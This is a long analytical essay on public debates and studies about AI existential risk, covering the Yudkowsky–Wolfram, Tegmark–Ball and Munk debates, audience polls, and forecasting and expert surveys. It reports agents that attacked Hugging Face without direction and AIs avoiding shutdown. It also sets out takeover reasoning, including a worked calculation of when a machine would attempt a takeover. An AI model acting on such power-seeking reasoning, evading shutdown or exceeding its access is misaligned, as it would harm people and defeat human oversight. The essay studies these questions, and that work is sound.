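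After four hours, even the sympathetic listener did not see why almost every goal would make a machine "go hard enough" to gather resources, though the listener accepted that a machine trying hard enough would do so. The listener also wondered why a machine told to copy a strawberry cell by cell would have to destroy the planet. A commenter replied that the copying would need decades of new technology and that a nuclear war might interrupt it, so the machine would take over the world if that gave it a better chance of finishing than leaving people alone. When the listener suggested that disabling the nuclear weapons would be easier, the commenter answered that countries could repair or replace them, so preventing a nuclear war for good would take about as much power as ruling the world.

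Whether a machine trying to copy a strawberry should attempt a takeover depends on the odds. Suppose it has a 90% chance of copying the strawberry if it leaves people alone, a 99% chance if it takes over successfully, and no chance if it tries to take over and fails. It should then attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is more than about 91%. A superintelligence might have such good odds, but a somewhat weaker machine would do better to copy the strawberry without attempting a takeover.

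Near the end, Wolfram asked Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous, because their intuitions differed. This exasperated one listener, who thought Yudkowsky had spent the past three hours trying to firm up those intuitions. The request was still fair, because a sceptic who doesn't find it obvious that intelligence plus a goal leads to extinction needs to see each step and its likelihood. The two men spent less than three and a half minutes on experts' estimates of the risk.

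### Diversion or groundwork?

Yudkowsky seems to have considered much of the conversation a diversion. As one commenter remembered it, he said towards the end that he was telling Wolfram the forest was on fire, and Wolfram was answering that they first had to define fire. He had made a similar point in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), where he used fire as an example of something people should observe before they try to define it.

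Some of the conversation deserved the complaint. When Yudkowsky said something to the effect that the universe runs on quarks whatever people believe about physics, Wolfram replied that quarks have different masses at different energy scales. Wolfram also argued that an AI might have a valid conception of physics quite alien to ours, but that the AI would still seem to us to obey our physics. As the listener pointed out, people could then use their own physics to work out whether the AI would kill them. The 48 minutes on ethics, identity, truth and quantum mechanics added almost nothing to the debate over any of the six claims.

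But the analogy with fire, like Byrnes's with the alien fleet, treats a prediction as something everyone can already see. Someone told that a fire is coming may sensibly ask what will burn and what will ignite it. Yudkowsky's objection to the phrase "AI risk" has the same weakness. MIRI (2025), the institute where he works, quotes him as saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk". Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's course, but he and Wolfram disagreed about the course AI would take.

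The discussion of goals from about 1:35 onwards was therefore mostly groundwork, and the earlier debates had suffered without it. It was slow partly because Wolfram asked what wanting is, when the useful question was how a trained system would behave once its circumstances changed. Once he reached that question, he could see why a machine might pursue something nobody had intended, which LeCun had tended to blame on stupid engineering. The digressions frustrated the listener, who still wondered whether Wolfram could have reached that point without them.

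### What listeners thought

New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) called the conversation long and rambling but much better than expected. The blogger had feared that the two would talk past each other, but thought they worked hard to understand one another whenever that began to happen. He said that they "find one another by the 4th hour" and that the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words. Mowshowitz, going by the live notes, thought the conversation was worth having but "not the conversation most worth having".

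LessWrong readers mostly blamed Wolfram. One called him deliberately obtuse and compared him to a smart teenager, but also thought Yudkowsky dwelt too long on contrived examples and failed to persuade people who didn't already know his ideas. On Mowshowitz's post, a commenter who had watched the whole recording defended Wolfram as a scientist who sometimes felt inclined to agree but thought it his duty to pick each claim apart first. Another replied that a responsible scientist would at least have skimmed Yudkowsky's main writings beforehand. The defender answered that many viewers would learn more from watching Wolfram think the subject through for the first time than from watching two experts start in the middle.

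According to a commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, some people on Twitter who want AI development to go faster wrote that "Eliezer got destroyed", apparently without having watched any of the debate. The commenter thought Wolfram had partly conceded, because he said in his closing remarks that he "could be convinced" and that he now understood Yudkowsky's point better. Wolfram also said he could not process much of the discussion in real time. Another commenter, impressed by how Wolfram had handled unfamiliar arguments, gave a 20% chance that within 18 months he would publicly oppose ambitious AI research, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic about it.

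## Max Tegmark and Dean Ball on banning superintelligence, 2025

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had defended the Munk motion in 2023, debated Dean Ball on whether governments should ban superintelligence. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. As a White House adviser, he had helped draft America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The debate took place on Doom Debates, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, asks guests how likely they think it is that AI will destroy humanity. Doom Debates (2025) released the episode on 21 November.

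The debate was prompted by the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had published on 22 October. Its signatories, who included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". They define superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". On the episode's page, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira gives the question as whether to ban developing artificial superintelligence until the same two conditions are met.

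*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that the speakers in Toronto should have argued about a policy, such as slowing down research, instead of whether a threat exists. The debate between Tegmark and Ball on banning superintelligence offers a test of that suggestion.

### From a ban to a licence

Ball had already attacked the statement on Twitter. Mowshowitz quotes him in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as saying he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to waiting until superintelligence was proven safe, because he did not see how research could continue in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

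In the debate, Ball said a law banning superintelligence would have to define it, and any definition might cover AI people would want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected one by about 2030, and did not think it would pose the risks Tegmark feared. He also argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he said, only a specially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly.

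Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms society will not accept and require companies to convince an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US drug regulator, that their systems would not cause them. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, not a ban.

A ban and a licensing requirement are related, since a licence requirement is a ban that ends when the applicant passes. Russell described the statement in similar terms, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But Tegmark had changed the proposal. The statement covers the development of superintelligence and requires scientific consensus and public support, whereas his proposed regulator would mostly rule on releases, with a few independent experts deciding. The difference matters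 because a rule about releases might not cover a developer's own tests, and agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in 2026. Ball was right to remark at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement.

Tegmark also overstated the public's support when he said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the poll that Hardin describes, 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, but the other 95% must include people with no opinion or with different complaints. The relevant figure for the statement is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

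### Who has to prove what

Tegmark wanted companies to have to prove their products safe, as makers of drugs and aeroplanes do. He complained that America had "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence". His main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have been useless, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make the company look for side effects and measure them.

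Tegmark said thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few of them were American because the FDA had refused to approve the drug, which makes the true history better evidence for licensing than his version.

Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could make such statements about a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark said a numerical limit would be enough, as when the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

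A limit like that is hard to establish by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a company would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a system might behave differently once it had an actual chance to take control. So Ball may be right that no company could pass. Tegmark accepted this for superintelligence, and thought a wait of 20 years would be "just fine". Even if they agreed that no company could pass the test for now, they could still disagree about whether that was a reason to drop the test or to stop building.

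Ball also put a burden of proof on regulators, saying that every new system of advance approval needs strong evidence that it is worth its costs, and that supporters of one for AI had not provided it. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, in 2024 because he wasn't convinced that the next, larger models would be dangerous. He had said that a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released one, o1, at about the time the governor vetoed the bill, and Ball went on to support a narrower successor, SB 53. He could now trace a path from a model that reasons about biology to a virus that somebody makes in a laboratory, but not a path to human extinction.

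### What regulators might do

Ball's strongest argument was that a licensing body could end up blocking useful models after its founders had left. He imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support the law, but its results wouldn't worry him, because he expected the justices to vote nine to nil that a useful GPT-7 was harmless. But he thought real politics would produce a panel of unions and other interested groups. If asked whether the model might lead to job losses or be "dangerous more nebulously", that panel could well block it.

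Ball also feared that rules preserve the assumptions of their time. The FDA tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, which he thought suited an era when doctors believed cancer was a single disease. He said licensing would raise the risk of his nightmare, a tyranny in which a small group controls the technology, a protected middle class lives off it and everybody else is powerless.

Tegmark agreed that such decisions could become very political. He suggested starting with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. This only partly answered Ball, who had objected that light requirements grow. Ball's preferred remedy was for companies to face lawsuits for the harm they cause, but Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits do not help in that case, and that the worst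 risks are a classic reason for governments to act in advance. He preferred that they act at physical bottlenecks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Ball also saw a major drawback in America slowing down while others did not. Tegmark replied that there were two races with China. One was for economic and military dominance, which he said controllable tools would win. The other was to release an uncontrollable superintelligence, which he called a "suicide race" that the Chinese Communist Party would not permit because it likes control. His prediction about Chinese policy is a guess, and the only direct evidence he gave for it in the debate was an anecdote from Elon Musk.

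### Where loss of control was argued and where it was assumed

When Shapira asked about his nightmare, Tegmark described robots that are better than people at every job, including mining and building robot factories. He said they would be "a new species" that no longer needed humans. He also said that Alan Turing had expected machines to take control by default, and that there was "absolutely no guarantee" of a good outcome.

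This is an argument that machines could do without people, but it gives no reason why they would take power from them. Neither man mentioned instrumental goals. Tegmark either assumed the prediction claim or relied on the authority of Turing, Hinton and Bengio for it. When Ball said that nobody had shown how extinction would work "mechanically", Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide could not have foreseen its effects either. That is a fair answer to a demand for a detailed story, but most new drugs do not cause birth defects, so he still needed a reason to expect superintelligence to be harmful.

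Tegmark and Ball argued about runaway improvement. Ball observed that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without this ever running out of control. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of the process and had slowed it down. He contrasted this with a nuclear explosion, where nobody intervenes and one splitting atom leads to two, then four, then eight. His reply shows why the historical record is limited evidence against runaway improvement, but it concerns how fast machines would improve, not what they would do afterwards. Shapira moved on before Ball could respond.

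Ball's own reason for doubting a takeover hardly came up. He said that companies would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, and Tegmark answered that they might not know. Ball gives a fuller reason in a later essay, titled *2023* despite its date, which the LessWrong post *What if superintelligence is just weak* quotes. He writes that even a misaligned AI without safeguards would "still fail" to take over the world, because too many of the steps would need money or depend on complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

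So Ball denies the takeover claim, and he could do so even if he accepted that machines would seek power. The post replies that an AI need not be all-powerful, only better than us, and notes that Ball imagines AI embedded in much of America's critical infrastructure. An AI already embedded there would have fewer steps left to take over. This is a good objection, and Tegmark could have made it in November, but nobody asked Ball why he thought the risk was so low.

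### "Over 90%" and "0.01%"

Shapira asked for probabilities 68 minutes into the recording. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said that if companies could still legally release superintelligence without approval, the chance of losing control was "definitely over 90%".

Tegmark's figure is at least 9,000 times Ball's, but they were estimating different things. Only Ball's scenario requires mass killing. Tegmark's figure also assumes no regulation, and he described himself as quite optimistic because he expected governments to step in. Ball called his nightmare of a powerless underclass "very likely". If that outcome were permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe under the broad definition that Griffiths had read out in Toronto. Tegmark had asked whether "a permanent 1984"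 counted as doom, and nobody answered him.

Neither number was well supported. Tegmark cited a paper he had written with three students about a method in which people supervise a superintelligence through a chain of weaker AI systems. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92% of the time. But failed supervision leads to disaster only if the supervised system does something terrible, and the percentage by itself doesn't establish that it would. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* defends a similar view by imagining cardiologists who read the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Such wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but people still have to judge the risk, because anyone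 who says that a licence costs too much is already comparing its cost with some estimate of the danger.

### Same policy, different odds

Shapira concluded that the two men's policies were "totally downstream" of their probabilities, and that if both had said 25% they would have proposed much the same thing. A simple calculation shows why this need not be so. Suppose a rule removes a fraction f of a probability p that AI kills all eight billion people, and that it costs K lives by delaying medical advances. Counting only expected deaths, the rule is worth having if

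p × f × 8 billion > K.

The values of f and K below are invented, and the calculation treats both men's figures as chances of extinction, although they were not exactly that.

| | p | f | Expected lives saved | K | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's figure, cheap rule | 0.01% | 50% | 400,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Tegmark's figure, cheap rule | 90% | 50% | 3.6 billion | 100,000 | Yes |
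| Ball's figure, costly rule | 0.01% | 50% | 400,000 | 10 million | No |
| Tegmark's figure, costly rule | 90% | 50% | 3.6 billion | 10 million | Yes |
| Both say 10%, one expects the rule to work | 10% | 50% | 400 million | 10 million | Yes |
| Both say 10%, the other expects it to fail | 10% | 1% | 8 million | 10 million | No |

Tegmark and Ball could agree on a rule that imposed little burden, even though their estimates of the risk were very different, and they nearly did. Ball said he would gladly see an agreed safety test for models and expected the companies to run it without a law, while Tegmark would have been happy to begin with his one light requirement. They disagreed about whether the burden of such a rule would grow.

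In the last two rows, people disagree about the rule even though they agree about the danger. Ball said that advance approval could turn out "worse for safety", which would make f negative. If he believed that, raising his probability from 0.01% to 25% would give him more reason to oppose licensing, though he would presumably want some other precaution. People who share Tegmark's alarm also differ over what to sign, and *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* answers objections from readers who already think a ban would be desirable.

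### Would a policy motion have helped in Toronto?

For more than an hour, Ball and Tegmark debated a ban by discussing turbine blades, sandwich shops and the FDA, and their disagreement about the danger stayed mostly hidden. Tegmark thought disaster was almost certain without regulation, while Ball thought it hardly worth considering. This became clear only when Shapira asked them directly, and he did not follow up, so listeners did not learn why they differed. Timing does not explain the difference, since Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball that autumn, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

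The policy question drew out points that the Munk motion had not. Ball had to describe the downsides of precaution and who might abuse it. He also named the evidence that had changed his mind when he explained his record on two Californian bills, and nobody in Toronto was as clear about what had changed theirs. The question also gave the speakers room to agree, and Tegmark warned Shapira early on that they might disappoint him by agreeing.

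Byrnes had complained that the Munk speakers kept shifting from whether a risk exists to what governments should do. A motion about slowing down research would have made that shift legitimate, and LeCun and Mitchell could have opposed it because of its drawbacks without saying how likely a catastrophe was. One podcast isn't enough to show which kind of motion is better, particularly as this host asks nearly everyone for a probability. But it suggests that a policy motion needs to be paired with a factual question narrower than Shapira's. Asking "If a superintelligence tried to take over, what would stop it?" would have led straight to Ball's reason for thinking it would fail.

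## What audience votes and structured discussions show

The organisers of the Munk Debate polled the audience before and after it, but the result is much less informative than it looks about whether public debates on AI risk change minds.

### The Toronto vote

Before the debate, 67% of voters supported the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and 33% opposed it. When asked, 92% said the speakers might change their minds. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the organisers had to ask for the second vote by email because the system in the hall had failed. The provisional count was 61% to 39%, and the final count still favoured the motion by 64% to 36%. Munk Debates scored this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, because the side that gains support wins.

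It is unknown how many people answered the email. Suppose that 500 people voted each time, and treat the two sets of ballots as independent random samples of the audience. The standard error of the change, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is then

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 500 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 500) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points. A swing at least as large as the one in Toronto would turn up about a third of the time even if opinion had not moved at all. With 2,500 ballots each time the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation.

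But more ballots would not remove the bias from who chose to reply. If 40% of the motion's supporters and 46% of its opponents answered the email, the count would come out at 64% to 36% even if nobody had changed their mind. The winning side's supporters may well have been keener to vote. The tally also moved by three points between the provisional and final counts, as much as the whole recorded swing.

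The totals also don't show how many people switched. In a notice about a news report on the debate, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three percentage points was the net change. The totals would be the same if 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes. To count the people who switched, the organisers would have had to compare each person's two votes.

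A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* suggested another explanation for the swing. People without a strong opinion who hear two equally clever-sounding teams disagree may drift towards fifty-fifty, whatever the teams say. Since 67% of the audience initially agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, this drift would have favoured LeCun and Mitchell.

Even a perfect count could not show which claim had persuaded anyone. One voter might have switched to no because LeCun convinced her that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, though neither of his opponents had said it does. Another might have switched because he trusted LeCun's guardrails. A third might have voted yes both times because she feared terrorists, without believing that a machine would ever seek power. The organisers would have learned more about the argument from one extra question, such as whether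 an advanced AI would resist being switched off, than they did from the vote.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) avoided one of these problems by matching each person's answers. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes about their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

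About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The change in the median overstates the effect, because a median can move a whole range when only a few people change their answers. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Another 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it, a split too uneven to attribute to chance.

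The changes depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

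It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among experts amounts to two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Having just learned a lot may have led some people to rate their earlier knowledge lower, which would exaggerate the pattern.

The audience was also very unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of those matched agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 96% afterwards. Their mean estimate of the risk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 in answer to a similar question, though that question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded.

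Soares co-wrote the study and was also its speaker. He and Kestin openly list most of its weaknesses, and nothing suggests that they miscounted, but someone with no stake in the answer should repeat it. The most useful addition would be a comparison group. If Mitchell had given a talk of the same length to a similar audience, and that audience's estimates had fallen by six points, this would indicate that audiences move towards whoever is speaking. Kestin raised objections, but as a moderator rather than an opponent trying to win.

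People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real learning. They may be right, but people who have only been swayed by a good speaker also feel surer of themselves.

### What winning teams do

A single event isn't enough to separate the effect of the format from that of the speakers. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) looked for patterns in 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, held between 2006 and 2015. Their format and scoring were much like those in Toronto.

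The researchers first identified each team's talking points, the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. They then looked for discussion points, new words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team used at least twice. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", for example, one team praised young people for volunteering more than any earlier generation. Their opponents, who won the debate, replied that the young volunteered to get into college.

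Winning teams took up more of the discussion points that their opponents had introduced. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of 50 such cases by hand and found that the team taking up the point challenged it in 26 and supported it in seven. The other 17 were unclear or did not really involve the same point. A model using these and similar measures predicted the winner up to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. How much each team talked did not predict the winner.

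This finding is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants debaters to answer one another. But the measure counts words, and a speaker can repeat an opponent's word while attacking something the opponent never said. If Bengio says that a machine would want to survive and LeCun twice replies that survival instincts come from evolution, the measure would count that as engaging with Bengio's point. So audiences could still be rewarding a confident strawman. The finding also doesn't show that taking up an opponent's points causes a team to win, since a team with the better case will find more to challenge.

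*Winning on the Merits* (2017), which also uses Intelligence Squared transcripts, reports a less encouraging pattern. Winning teams tended to shift the discussion to topics that were strong for them and weak for their opponents. For a sceptic of AI risk, the drive claim is such a topic, as it was for LeCun in Toronto. A speaker can gain votes by staying on it, even though listeners need him to move on if they want to know whether machines will seek power. Intelligence Squared debates are more structured than most and have more educated audiences, so the pattern may not hold on a podcast or on Twitter.

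Comparing the debaters' premises would reveal more than comparing their words. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, breaks down the arguments for and against alarm into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. In the Toronto debate, the same method could distinguish Bengio's causal premise, that survival helps a machine reach its goals, from the premise LeCun denied.

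### Eight weeks instead of ninety minutes

In April and May 2023, while LeCun and Yudkowsky were arguing on Twitter, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether more time and no audience would help people who disagreed about AI risk reach agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

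Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics took part in the project. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and talked in pairs by video. In each call they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for cruxes, the questions on which their disagreement depended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

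The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that small fall. Six members of the worried group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

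The two groups were much closer on some other questions:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
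| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics mostly expected the danger from AI to take centuries longer to arrive, rather than expecting AI to stay weak or harmless. The definition of existential catastrophe also matters, because it required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people would not have counted, although it could under the definition Griffiths used in Toronto. One worried participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe that met the definition.

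Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The second is close to the prediction claim, and the third is part of the takeover claim. Neither group based its position on the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power.

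The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes that could be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would matter to them. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Yet for a typical pair, knowing the answer would on average shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

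Some arithmetic shows why a good crux can do so little. To illustrate a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Even after more than tripling, which is a large change of mind, the estimate is still far from 20%.

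The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a much more striking example of agents seeking access and information than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023. It did not settle the METR question, which was about copying and shutdown, but new forecasts from the same 22 people would be useful.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, yet their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 100. This is evidence against the idea that people would agree about AI risk if they stopped misrepresenting each other. The deeper differences were about what to trust. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

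The possibility claim is an exception. Several sceptics thought their own low estimates were alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. These sceptics could have sided with Bengio in a vote on the Munk motion.

The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly and communicated well, so they can't represent the public. They also didn't have to perform for an audience. The lack of change in their views suggests that Yudkowsky and LeCun were never likely to persuade each other, however well they argued. It is weaker evidence about newcomers in the audience, who changed their views most at Harvard.

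Collaborations between opponents seem to change minds somewhat more often in ordinary research. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with a rival whether either of them had shifted their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did. Such scholars can often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for forecasts about 2100.

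### Do the experts know the argument?

Unlike the forecasters in the institute's study, most people who build AI have not spent weeks reading about AI risk, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mainly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from industry and 9% from AI safety researchers.

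In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% of these experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, the 21% are those who said they knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard the term, and the true share is probably higher. Even so, most of these experts could not have explained an idea on which much of the public argument depends.

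Respondents could accept the conclusion without knowing the name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. This result is hard to interpret because the wording doesn't distinguish the claim that AI would develop such drives from the view that it would protect itself only as a means to other goals. LeCun and Bengio never clarified this distinction on stage either.

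Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of the others. The first group contained only about 23 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Worry may also lead people to read about the subject, rather than the reverse. The forecasters are better evidence, because the sceptics among them read about the subject and remained sceptical.

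Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a modest effect. About one in ten people responded, so those who already cared about AI safety may also be overrepresented.

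Speakers in a staged debate can't assume that even a technical audience knows what instrumental convergence means. Russell's coffee robot example takes a minute to describe and would have helped most of the people Field surveyed understand what the dispute was about, though it might not have persuaded them.

### A statement written together

In 2025, members of two camps wrote a joint article instead of debating. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon transforms the world. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop that July, members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The AI researcher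 Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of what they agreed on, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November.

The document contains 11 points. Its signatories agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to keep current systems from controlling critical infrastructure or having enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also support outside audits and whistleblower protections, and think that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous.

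This is more agreement than any of the staged debates produced, and the method probably helped. Opponents were editing the same document, so they could correct any view wrongly attributed to them. The signatories also defined their most troublesome term, "strong AGI", as AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as the best people. But they were volunteers who already wanted to find agreement and had months to do so.

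They also agreed without deciding whether AI would seek power. Someone can refuse to let an AI run a power station because it might seek control or because it might make a stupid mistake. This kind of agreement makes policy easier, as when Tegmark and Ball came close to agreeing on a light safety test, but it doesn't help settle whether AI will seek power.

Agreement also doesn't make a forecast accurate. The signatories all wrote that AI before strong AGI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast.

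The agreement covers mainly the next few years, which is consistent with the forecasting study. Participants in that study who disagreed enormously about 2100 had similar expectations for the near term, so most of what happens by 2030 would do little to settle their dispute. The signatories disagree about what comes later. Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI can make up for imperfect alignment. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.
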